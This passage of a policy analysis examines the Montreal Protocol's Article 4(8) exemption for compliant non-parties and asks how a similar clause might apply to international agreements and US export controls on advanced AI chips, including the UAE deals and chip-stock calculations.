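All fifteen named states were already moving toward ratification. Twelve ratified within about a year of their first exemption, and two of them, Nicaragua and Jordan, had ratified before receiving it. Jordan ratified the London Amendment five days before the 1993 meeting opened, but the amendment did not take effect for it until the following February. Turkey took seventeen months to ratify, and Poland took almost three years.

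The exemptions were also short. Apart from the loosely worded decision of 1994, every one after Colombia's had an end date less than a year away. Tajikistan's case is the best evidence that the Parties meant those dates, because they let its exemption lapse although it had still not ratified. Poland may have fared better in the 1990s. The 1994 decision referred to its eligibility for 1995–96, but the London Amendment did not take effect for Poland until 31 December 1996, and UNEP lists no further decision to cover the gap.

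### Full obligations, no vote and no money

A non-party certified under the clause had to meet every limit and enforce the trade bans, but it could not vote on either and received no money from the Multilateral Fund. The fund, which the Parties agreed to create in London in 1990, pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of following the Protocol, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory to another gas. Developed countries contribute according to the United Nations' scale of assessments. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the projects, and four agencies, including the World Bank, help carry them out.

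The sums were large for a treaty of this kind. According to the OECD, the Parties set $160 million for 1991–93 and added $80 million to cover India and China. They then agreed on $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. In 1997 the World Bank expected its $250 million of projects to eliminate over 50,000 ODP tonnes, or just under $5,000 a tonne. The United Nations Development Programme's projects cost about $7,800 a tonne. At those rates, a developing country that used 100 ODP tonnes a year gave up roughly $500,000 to $800,000 by staying outside the Protocol.

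Armenia is the clearest case of a country that complied and still could not get money from the Multilateral Fund. It had joined the Protocol but not the London Amendment, and the Parties had recently reclassified it as a developing country. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/27* of November 2003, the Parties noted that ratifying the London Amendment was "a precondition for Multilateral Fund funding" and congratulated Armenia on keeping to the CFC freeze without financial help. Armenia acceded to the amendment on 26 November, twelve days after the meeting ended. The government must have started the process earlier, so the decision cannot have been the only cause, but the prospect of funding was an obvious reason to finish.

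Former communist countries that did not count as developing had a similar incentive to join. They could not use the Multilateral Fund, but the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, had approved nearly $120 million for ozone projects in eleven countries by 1997. The OECD reports that more funding would follow once the remaining eligible countries had joined the Protocol.

Money and votes are a good explanation for why full non-parties joined instead of applying for a determination, but they explain much less about late ratifiers, which kept their vote. The seven states exempted in 2012 had all ratified the London Amendment years earlier, so they had already met the condition the Parties set for Armenia.

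Rich countries, by contrast, had a financial incentive to stay out, because joining meant paying into the Fund. The 1994–96 budget averaged $170 million a year, so a country assessed at 1% owed $1.7 million a year. A rich country that complied without joining would have saved that money and kept its trade. None is known to have tried, so there must have been other reasons to join.

### Joining added little to the cost of complying

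Only a state that already keeps the limits can use the clause. Such a state has done most of what membership would require, and the rest is mainly legislation, reporting and, since the 1997 amendment, a licensing system. A developing country could even lighten its obligations by joining, because it could then use the ten-year delay.

The later history of the twelve full non-parties that sent data in 1993 supports this explanation. The Committee had accepted the figures from Myanmar and Viet Nam. Myanmar joined the London Amendment a week after the Bangkok meeting opened, and Viet Nam did so in January 1994. A state cannot accept the amendment without joining the Protocol, so both were then full members. The Comoros, Congo and Mali followed before the end of 1994. These five states either never faced a choice between a permanent exemption and membership, or settled it quickly.

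Joining had looked more expensive at first. The OECD found that, apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined until after the London meeting of 1990, and India and China made their membership conditional on adequate funding. Substitutes for CFCs turned out to be cheaper and faster to develop than almost anyone had predicted. Industry had warned that they would be expensive and slow to arrive. If those warnings had been right, more governments might have hesitated to join, but fewer could have met the clause's test.

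Governments could be slow to accept an amendment even when doing so cost them little. Lesotho accepted the London Amendment in April 2010, almost twenty years after the Parties adopted it. Most of the named exemptions went to governments in this position, which had stated no objection to an amendment but had not completed their approval procedures in time.

### Changing the definition instead

The clause did not become routine for the many states that ratified late, largely because the Parties found it easier to decide that most of these states did not count as non-parties.

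The HCFC dispute illustrates this best. Twenty states had asked for a determination in 2003, and Decision XV/3 resolved nineteen of those applications by interpreting a phrase. Fifteen states were exempted from the ban because they were developing countries, and another four avoided it by filing certificates, which left only Belarus.

Adopting a new definition also let the Meeting avoid ruling on any individual applicant, including the seven with possible breaches.

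This cannot explain why the Parties granted hardly any exemptions in the 1990s, after they had promised to grant future ones only under Article 4(8).

### The outsider that could not apply

Most outsiders eventually joined the Protocol, and Taiwan was the one lasting exception. A permanent exemption would have suited it, but the clause covers only states. This explains only one missing case in the table, but the case is important. No other outsider is known to have asked to comply and trade indefinitely without joining, so the Parties never had to decide whether to allow it.

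### Did the trade bans bring states in?

If fear of the bans drove states to join, that would help explain why so few needed an exemption. Most writers on the Protocol think the bans did lead states to join, though they have found it hard to separate the effect of the bans from that of the Fund.

The economist Scott Barrett made the theoretical case in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997). In his model, a threat to stop trading with outsiders works only if enough countries have already joined. With too few members, carrying out the threat would hurt them too much for it to be believable. Once membership passes a certain number, members gain by carrying out the threat and outsiders are better off joining, so every country joins and no trade is restricted. A treaty of this kind therefore needs a minimum membership before it takes effect. The Protocol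 required ratification by at least eleven states that accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. Barrett's result is theoretical, so it is not evidence that the threat decided any particular country's choice.

The OECD considers South Korea perhaps the most important example, and its account draws partly on Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996). Korea had good reasons to stay out. Its production of the gases rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of adapting far exceeded the help it could expect from the Fund. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992.

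That is good evidence that the threat mattered, because the financial incentive was weak. But part of the threat was never carried out. Korea seems to have joined to avoid a restriction on its electronics, which were mostly made with CFCs but did not contain them, and in 1993 the Parties decided not to ban such products.

The OECD lists several motives Korea shared with other countries, such as public concern about the ozone layer, the ten-year delay and multinational companies' signals that they were abandoning CFCs. It concludes that nobody can separate the contributions of the different incentives. In its view, the Fund was critical for bringing in India and China, and once they had joined, the trade bans made joining in almost every other country's interest. Victor also thought the threat of trade restrictions helped explain the high membership. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*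 (DeSombre 2000) describes the special treatment of developing countries, particularly the Fund, as the means of bringing them in. DeSombre saw a risk that large developing countries that had joined on those terms would still refuse to give up the gases.

The dates when states ratified the London Amendment allow a rough test. A state had to ratify by 12 May 1993 to avoid the ban on Annex B substances that began in August. The table compares ratifications between the Copenhagen meeting and that deadline with ratifications in the periods of equal length before and after.

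| Period of 168 days | States ratifying the London Amendment |
|---|---|
| 11 June to 25 November 1992 | 12 |
| 26 November 1992 to 12 May 1993 | 25 |
| 13 May to 27 October 1993 | 8 |

The Parties made the Fund permanent at Copenhagen, which could explain some of the rise but not the fall after May, when the Fund still existed. Greece ratified on 11 May, one day before the deadline, and as a developed country it had no money to gain from the Fund. The bunching therefore looks like a response to the ban. It does not prove that the ban increased membership in the long run, since some of the 25 may just have joined a few months earlier than they otherwise would have.

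### A clause that failed, or one that nobody needed

Few states used Article 4(8). Its conditions may have been too hard to meet or its benefits too small, or states may not have needed it because they could join the treaty without much trouble.

Whether such limited use counts as failure depends on what the clause was for. Governments that wanted every state to join the Protocol had reason to be pleased that so few chose to comply without joining. The exemption's availability also supported the GATT argument for the trade bans, however few states used it. But if the clause was meant to give states a lasting alternative to membership, it achieved almost nothing.

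The evidence mostly suggests that full non-parties made little use of the clause because they didn't need it. Few remained outside the Protocol by the mid-1990s, large numbers joined, and those that joined got more than a determination could have given them. This explanation is weakest for 1993, when four full non-parties satisfied the Committee but the Parties gave them no determination. At least two of the four joined so soon afterwards that the refusal can have done them little harm.

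The late ratifiers are harder to explain. According to the OECD, 163 states had ratified the Protocol as of 1997, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment. The other 47 were formally subject to the ban on trade in Annex B substances, and none had a determination under Article 4(8). By DeSombre's count, 34 parties to the Protocol had still not ratified the amendment by September 1999. If the ban was hurting these states, it is strange that none of them used a clause designed to lift it.

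Three of them, Nicaragua, Sudan and Yugoslavia, had even passed the Committee's review in 1993, but they did not accept the London Amendment until 1999, 2002 and 2005 respectively. Yugoslavia was under a United Nations trade embargo for the first few years anyway. Nicaragua is more puzzling, because it spent six years under the Annex B ban without a determination, then received one in 2012 to cover a five-week gap.

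This is probably because the bans covered different gases. Late ratifiers in the 1990s could still buy the CFCs in the original treaty, which kept their refrigerators running, and lost access only to some solvents and less common CFCs. HCFCs were widely used by 2003 and 2012, so a ban on them would have had an immediate effect. States requested exemptions mainly when a ban on an important gas was about to begin.

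Trade records could test this. If Nicaragua and Sudan bought no methyl chloroform or carbon tetrachloride in those years and had no shortage, they did not need the clause. If they wanted the chemicals and went without, the clause did not help them. If they went on buying from Parties, the ban itself was not working, and an exemption from it was worth little. This last possibility is real, since Kazakhstan went on consuming HCFCs long after the ban should have stopped most of its supply. Exporters' reports to the Secretariat did not name the buyers, so the evidence would have to come from customs records in the exporting countries.

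It would also help to know why governments did not apply. A letter in which a ministry explained that it had considered Article 4(8) but could not meet the data requirements would be evidence of failure, whereas a letter explaining that it saw no point in applying because ratification was due soon would be evidence of success. Hong Kong's file is closer to the second case, since officials treated the exemption as a stopgap until the amendment took effect.

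### How two other regimes treat outsiders

Under CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, Parties deal with outsiders one shipment at a time. The convention normally requires a permit for each specimen of a listed plant or animal. Under Article X, a Party trading with a state outside the convention may accept comparable documents from that state's competent authorities if they substantially conform to the convention's requirements. Each Party decides for itself, so an outsider does not have to wait for an annual meeting or prove that its whole country complies. This is much easier to use than Article 4(8), but it suits wildlife better than CFCs. A document can state where a particular parrot came from and whether its capture was legal, but the limit on CFCs applies to a country's total production, which no document attached to a cylinder of CFC-12 can verify. A CITES permit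 is also only as reliable as the office that issued it, and the Parties later recommended checks on which foreign authorities to trust.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear material and technology, made an exception for one large outsider, India. Its guidelines generally bar such exports to a state without nuclear weapons status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless the state puts all its nuclear facilities under international inspection. India had never joined that treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. In September 2008, after a long American campaign, the Group agreed by consensus to let its members supply India's civilian programme. India had promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspection, continue its moratorium on testing and follow the Group's export rules. The exemption was almost the reverse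 of an Article 4(8) determination, because India did not have to meet the standard that the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets for most of its members, it did not promise to join, and the exemption had no end date. India has since imported uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada, and remains outside the treaty.

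## AI chip rules and treaty proposals that admit outside states on conditions

An AI compute agreement is an agreement among states to limit or monitor the chips and data centres used for advanced AI. None is in force, but researchers have published outlines and one full draft treaty. The United States, whose companies design most of the chips, controls exports under its own law. Some of these proposals and rules require a buyer's government to join an agreement, some favour allies, and some require evidence of how a state or company behaves. The text of Article 4(8) also requires evidence of a state's behaviour, although the Parties used it mainly for states that were about to ratify.

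### Certifying states by how they regulate

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole states, and not individual companies, as meeting minimum safety standards. It would work like this:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on standards for AI companies, data centres and the regulators themselves.
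2. The organisation checks whether a state has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them.
3. Other states refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export AI chips to those states.
4. As an option, a state must adopt these trade restrictions itself before it can be certified.

The optional step has the same effect as the words "and this Article" in Article 4(8), because every newly certified state would close its market to uncertified states. Trager and colleagues think this would make enforcement the default, since a government would need political effort to stop enforcing the rules. They also see a risk that if one large market left, others would drop the requirement too.

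Under one example of the standards, a state would have to license any AI model trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic done in training), any company that trains models above a set size, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Data centres would have to account for every such chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. Most of these requirements concern licensing, which Article 4(8) does not require.

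That makes the judgement harder, because a certifier would have to decide whether a foreign regulator was effective, whereas the Implementation Committee could compare a reported total with a published limit. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' defences against money laundering, partly by whether they achieve 11 defined outcomes. They report that 76% of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Outside assessment can evidently change how governments regulate, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

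A state could be certified without being a member of any particular body. Trager and colleagues suggest that the certifying organisation could even be a private non-profit like ICANN, which administers internet domain names, so it might not need a treaty. A state that failed certification would lose its trade, and even a certified state might be refused chips. In a footnote they call certification "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for exports, since exporting countries already weigh other factors. Article 4(8) similarly says that trade with a complying non-party "may" be permitted, which does not guarantee it.

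One objection is that foreign inspectors could steal technical secrets. Trager and colleagues answer that national regulators would inspect the companies, and the organisation would inspect only the regulators unless a state asked it to inspect the companies too. The organisation would therefore rely on each state's own regulator for most of its information, much as the Implementation Committee relied on states' own figures.

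Another objection is that powerful states might use the organisation to keep rivals out. The proposal would reserve some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology, and others for states without such industries. This might persuade the powerful states to take part, but it would not stop them from voting against a rival's certificate. Trager and colleagues also consider a club of aligned countries with its own standards. They expect it would be quicker to set up and its members would share more information, but other states would see it as less legitimate and be less likely to comply.

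They think WTO law would probably allow the trade restrictions. Besides the health exception that the 1987 experts relied on, GATT lets a member take action that it considers "necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". This security exception does not forbid discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, so an AI agreement would have less legal need than the Protocol did to exempt compliant outsiders. But the security exception applies only in certain circumstances, such as war or an emergency in international relations. If a WTO panel found that none of these existed, exporters would have to rely on the health exception, and exempting compliant outsiders would again help their legal case.

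A later proposal comes closer to the wording of Article 4(8). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would restrict exports of large quantities of the most advanced chips to states "which have not been determined to be compliant" with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. The agreement is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material is under IAEA inspection.

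The paper also describes the agreement as restricting the access of "non-participating states", which is a different test. A country might accept the agency's inspections but not want to join the export agreement, perhaps because it sells chips to a neighbour that refuses inspection. It could buy chips under the first description, once the agency had approved it, but not under the second, so a treaty would have to specify which test applies.

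### A draft treaty that requires membership

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer no such route in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Members would have 120 days to put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in declared facilities open to inspectors.

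Article I of the draft allows only members to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Under Article VI, a technical body must authorise every sale of AI chips, with a presumption of approval for buyers in member states and a presumption of denial for all others. The presumption of denial can be overcome, but Article VI sets no standard for doing so, and Article I seems to rule out exceptions for non-members for anything but small quantities.

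An outsider would therefore gain very little by keeping to the limits. A country might stay outside the treaty, train no models above 10²² FLOP and invite inspectors into all its data centres. If it ordered ten H100s, the technical body would still presume that the order should be refused, although a private citizen of a member state could keep ten H100s at home. The country would have to respect the limits anyway, because Article XII lets members use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against the pursuit of superintelligence anywhere.

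An outsider could still rent computing power from data centres in member states, where inspectors would monitor how the chips were used. Scher and colleagues note that members could also ban such rentals if necessary.

They are this strict mainly because they think one failure anywhere would be fatal. They credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states but point out that India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. They also want to reward states that join with access to chips.

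The risk of a single failure is a good argument for inspecting all countries, but a weaker one for requiring them to join. An outsider whose data centres were all inspected would be no more dangerous than a member inspected just as fully. Members can also leave, so the draft restricts sales of chip-making equipment even among members, in case a country joins, builds factories and then withdraws.

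Scher and colleagues could reply that inspecting data centres is not enough, because members must also restrict research, protect whistleblowers and open suspected sites to inspectors within 24 hours. An outsider that accepted all of this would have little reason not to join. Most states that complied with the Protocol from outside followed roughly this path and became members.

The reply does not work for a place that cannot join, such as Taiwan, because the draft is an agreement among states. Scher and colleagues themselves report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Read literally, the draft would create a presumption against selling TSMC the equipment it needs, unless members treated Taiwan as covered by China's membership.

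Joining would also give a state less influence than joining the Protocol did. An Executive Council would govern the treaty. The United States and China would be its only initial members, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond quickly, and they expect it to admit other influential states later. Until then, a country such as Brazil would have no vote on the training limits even if it joined. Its reasons for joining would be access to chips and protection from a superintelligence built elsewhere.

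### How little these proposals borrow from the Protocol

The AI proposals draw mostly on nuclear, aviation and arms-control treaties. Scher and colleagues cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Suppliers Group as precedents for their embargo on outsiders, but mention the Montreal Protocol as a treaty that led Congress to change American law. Trager and colleagues include an article on the Protocol's compliance system in their bibliography, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists the Protocol in its references, alongside the Paris Agreement and several arms-control treaties.

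Exemptions for compliant outsiders may get so little attention because the AI proposals take arms control as their precedent, and there a country that refuses to sign is usually viewed with suspicion. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol were more often small ones whose parliaments were slow to ratify it.

### The American framework of January 2025

The United States came closest to a worldwide system of conditional access in the last days of the Biden administration. On 15 January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework, which became known as the *AI Diffusion Rule*, divided the world into three groups.

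| Destination | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | few limits |
| Most other countries, including India, Malaysia and the Gulf states | licences, up to a total of about 50,000 H100s per country for 2025–27 |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and Macau | presumption of denial |

The United States could include Taiwan because the rule lists destinations, and a destination need not be a state.

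Companies in the middle group could exceed the country limit by becoming validated end users, the rule's term for trusted data-centre operators. They had to meet security standards for their buildings, networks, staff and suppliers, and report to BIS. An operator based in an allied country needed only one approval to build in most of the world, as long as it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. American operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An operator based in the middle group got a separate allowance for each country, which rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

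The framework therefore sorted countries by alliance and then let companies in the middle group qualify for more chips through their conduct. A company in China could not have left the bottom group that way. The White House also offered to double the limit for a country that signed an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with American policy.

Supporters could present this as a fair exchange. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the aim as giving the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips to destinations and companies willing to accept safety and security measures. Chip companies and some allies and partner governments objected strongly. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not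 enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS as calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler replacement.

Much of the rule's complexity came from offering the middle group a way to qualify. A rule that admitted allies and refused everybody else would have been simpler, but it would have given a careful operator in India or Brazil nothing to work towards. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how many operators would have met the conditions.

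Replacing the 2025 framework took a long time. BIS sent a new rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not formally remove most of the framework until 19 November 2026.

### American rules in late 2026

The rule that removed the framework also introduced new controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes, which took effect the same day. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to:

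- countries that BIS lists for national security or missile concerns, or because of an arms embargo;
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on to others, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States;
- data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

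The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of a chip's speed, or about 760 H100s by Scher and colleagues' figure of 15,824 units each. A separate, older license requirement covers chips sold to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever the chips are going. BIS confirmed this requirement in guidance issued in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*.

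BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by renting chips in third countries. Scher and colleagues would allow outsiders to rent chips because inspectors would see what the chips were doing. The American rule has no such inspectors, so it depends on who the customer is.

In the five newly listed countries, the buyer's nationality matters more than its conduct in determining whether a chip sale needs a licence. Suppose a Malaysian company and a company with an American parent run identical data centres in Malaysia, with the same security and customers. Only the Malaysian company's supplier needs a licence, which BIS may still grant. The other company's supplier doesn't need one but must report the sale.

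China, the country these rules are mainly aimed at, can buy some chips. In BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, the bureau moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions, as the Federal Register sets them out, include:

- shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States;
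- production for China may not use foundry capacity that American customers need;
- the chips may not go to a prohibited military use or user;
- the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

Only the last two concern the buyer's behaviour. The others protect American customers, and none requires the Chinese government to limit or report anything. On 20 November 2026, the day after the new rule took effect, Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) reported that American officials had approved sales to Chinese companies by Nvidia and AMD, the two biggest American designers of AI chips.

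### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most favourable terms of any Gulf country. In May 2025 it and the United States agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, put much of that framework into law. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves individual buyers rather than the country as a whole.

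| Buyer in the UAE | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | no licence needed |
| State-owned companies and government contractors | no automatic approval |
| Listed American companies and their subsidiaries | no licence needed |
| Two listed Emirati AI companies | no licence needed, but must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep this status |
| Other companies | licence needed unless BIS approves them case by case |

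In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) names G42 and Core42 as the Emirati companies on the list and Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American ones.

BIS justified the UAE's new status mainly by its alliance with the United States. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, Emirati help during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that BIS keeps an export control officer there. When companies apply individually, BIS considers their "compliance capabilities and track record" as one part of a wider judgement about American security and foreign policy.

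The deadline for the two Emirati companies resembles the Parties' treatment of late ratifiers. The companies have access now because they are expected to become insiders soon. If they miss the deadline, they must be judged like any other applicant.

Saudi Arabia has not received the same status and remains on the missile-technology list, so its companies still need licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes both countries as having bet heavily on Nvidia, which leaves their plans exposed to trouble at one company as well as to US government decisions.

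### Membership, alliance or conduct

The table sorts the schemes by the test that matters most in each.

| Scheme | Main test | Who decides | Can a state outside qualify by its conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | conduct | an international organisation, then each exporting state | yes, but exporters may still refuse |
| Secure Chips Agreement, 2025 | conduct, and possibly membership | probably an international agency | unclear |
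| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | membership | a technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | no, though it may rent computing power |
| US framework, January 2025 (withdrawn) | alliance, then companies' conduct | the US government | partly, by signing an agreement with the United States |
| US licences for China, January 2026 | American supply and companies' conduct | the US government | no, only companies apply |
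| US rule for the UAE, July 2026 | alliance, then companies' conduct | the US government | partly, since BIS gave weight to its export controls |
| US rule of November 2026 | location and nationality | the US government | no, only companies apply |

Unlike Article 4(8), none of the American rules lets a government prove, against a published standard and before other governments, that it deserves access.

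The best defence of the American approach is that a record of good behaviour does not show what a government will do with the chips in five years, and an alliance may be a better guide. If a state built up its computing power under a certificate and then turned hostile, it would be hard to take that power away. A single government can also use secret intelligence that it would not share with an assembly, and can change its decision quickly.

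But alliances change too, and some of the reasons BIS gave for trusting the UAE have little to do with where the chips will end up. A trillion dollars of investment may make a government reluctant to offend the United States, but it does not stop a company from renting its chips to the wrong customer. Critics of the July rule have raised similar security concerns. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the new status would improve security. BIS also has real safeguards, including an officer in the UAE and vetting of individual companies, but it has not explained how much they counted in its decision. Countries such as Indonesia and Brazil therefore cannot tell whether better export controls would earn them the same terms, or whether they would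 also need to help in a war.

Frequent rule changes make planning harder still. In less than two years, Malaysia faced a limit of about 50,000 H100s, then had no general licence requirement that BIS enforced, and then needed licences again. Exemptions under Article 4(8) were also short, but a state could stop needing them by ratifying an amendment. The nearest equivalent for a Malaysian data-centre company is to become a subsidiary of an American one.

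## What would change if the clause were written for AI chips

An AI version of Article 4(8) would let members sell chips to an outside state that kept the agreement's limits and could prove it. Drafters could copy the clause's structure: a rule, data, a reviewer, a decision and a duty not to supply other outsiders. They could also copy the end dates that the Parties added in practice. Most of the content would have to change, because a chip keeps working for years after delivery, whereas a country that uses CFCs has to keep buying them.

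### Flows and stocks

Suppose a country outside the Protocol uses 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 a year to service refrigerators and has 300 tonnes in warehouses. (These figures, and those for the chip-buying country below, are invented.) If its exemption lapses and suppliers obey the ban, the stock runs out in less than four months. After that, the refrigerators keep working until they leak, but nobody can refill them.

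Now suppose a country has bought chips under a similar exemption and holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, meaning as much computing power as 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its stock changes each year as follows:

K(t+1) = (1 − d) × K(t) + N(t)

K(t) is the country's stock of chips at the start of year t, d is the share of that stock that fails or goes out of service during the year, and N(t) is the number of new chips that arrive. Ending the exemption reduces N to zero at best and does not remove the chips the country already has. If no new chips arrive, the country still has K(0) × (1 − d)^t chips after t years.

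The result depends on d, and the evidence on it conflicts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 30% a year, based on failures among the 18,688 graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer between 2012 and 2019. Newer hardware seems to last longer. Google has said that it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020 (both cited by the blogger Goedecke). An academic cluster reportedly lost less than 20% of its chips in six years, which implies a rate below 4% a year. The table therefore uses both 5% and 30%.

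| Years after the exemption lapses | Stock if 5% retire each year | Stock if 30% retire each year | Share of world stock (5% case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 70,000 | 0.19% |
| 2 | 90,250 | 49,000 | 0.07% |
| 3 | 85,700 | 34,300 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 77,400 | 16,800 | 0.004% |

The last column starts from a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents, a figure based on a correction that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, made to its data in April 2026. It also assumes that the stock grows 2.5-fold each year. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions have grown at that rate since 2024.

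A country that wants to compete with the leading AI companies would therefore feel the loss of its exemption within a year or two. But if the agreement exists to prevent dangerous training runs, the total number of chips the country still has matters more. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak, 100,000 chips could reach that total in seven hours. The 16,800 left after five years of heavy losses would need less than two days.

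Smuggling would slow the decline further. If 30% of chips were retired each year, smuggling in 10,000 a year would keep the stock from falling below about 33,000.

Old chips may go out of use before they break. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) says that an H100 becomes nearly worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output. That is a good argument about companies that can buy newer chips, but a government that cannot buy them, and wants computing power for its own purposes, has more reason to keep the old ones running. Software can also make old chips faster. According to Fortune (2025), analysts at Alpine Macro found that it could double or triple the A100's original performance.

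### The rule to be met

The Protocol limits annual production and consumption. A yearly limit on chip purchases would be easy to write but would let a country build up a large stock. If it bought 20,000 H100-equivalents a year and lost 5% of its stock annually, it would have about 160,000 after ten years without breaking the limit. An AI agreement would therefore need to limit how many chips a state holds or how it uses them. Limits on use would address the danger more directly, but no one can tell from a count of chips whether they ran one enormous training job or thousands of small ones.

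Either kind of limit needs a common unit, as the Protocol needed ODP tonnes. For AI chips, that unit is the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts one H100 as about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so a state with 1,000 H100s and 3,000 Trainium2s would hold about 3,000 H100-equivalents.

The unit is less stable than ODP, though. Epoch AI bases it on how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that world capacity measured this way grew 2.6 times in a year, while capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6 times. If the parties revised the unit to reflect such changes, a certified state could exceed its limit without buying more chips, but without revisions the limit would gradually stop measuring what the parties cared about.

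### Counting and locating chips in 2026

The Implementation Committee could rely on governments to report national totals, but nobody publishes such totals for chips. You et al. found that most companies do not disclose how many they sell, so researchers estimate sales from revenue, prices and the size of data centres. Estimates can differ widely. You et al. estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, produced about 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only those made entirely in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the computing power available to China. The one based on chip supplies is 2.7 million H100-equivalents and the one based on demand is 2.8 million, but the demand estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

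A treaty could improve on this by requiring manufacturers to report the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip. That should be easier than tracking CFCs, since few companies make these chips and each one is a separate object worth tens of thousands of dollars. But manufacturers often don't know where their chips end up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that the company sells chips to computer makers, who build them into systems for data centres and cloud providers (Deccan Chronicle, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*, 2026). So a registry would have to record every later sale of each chip.

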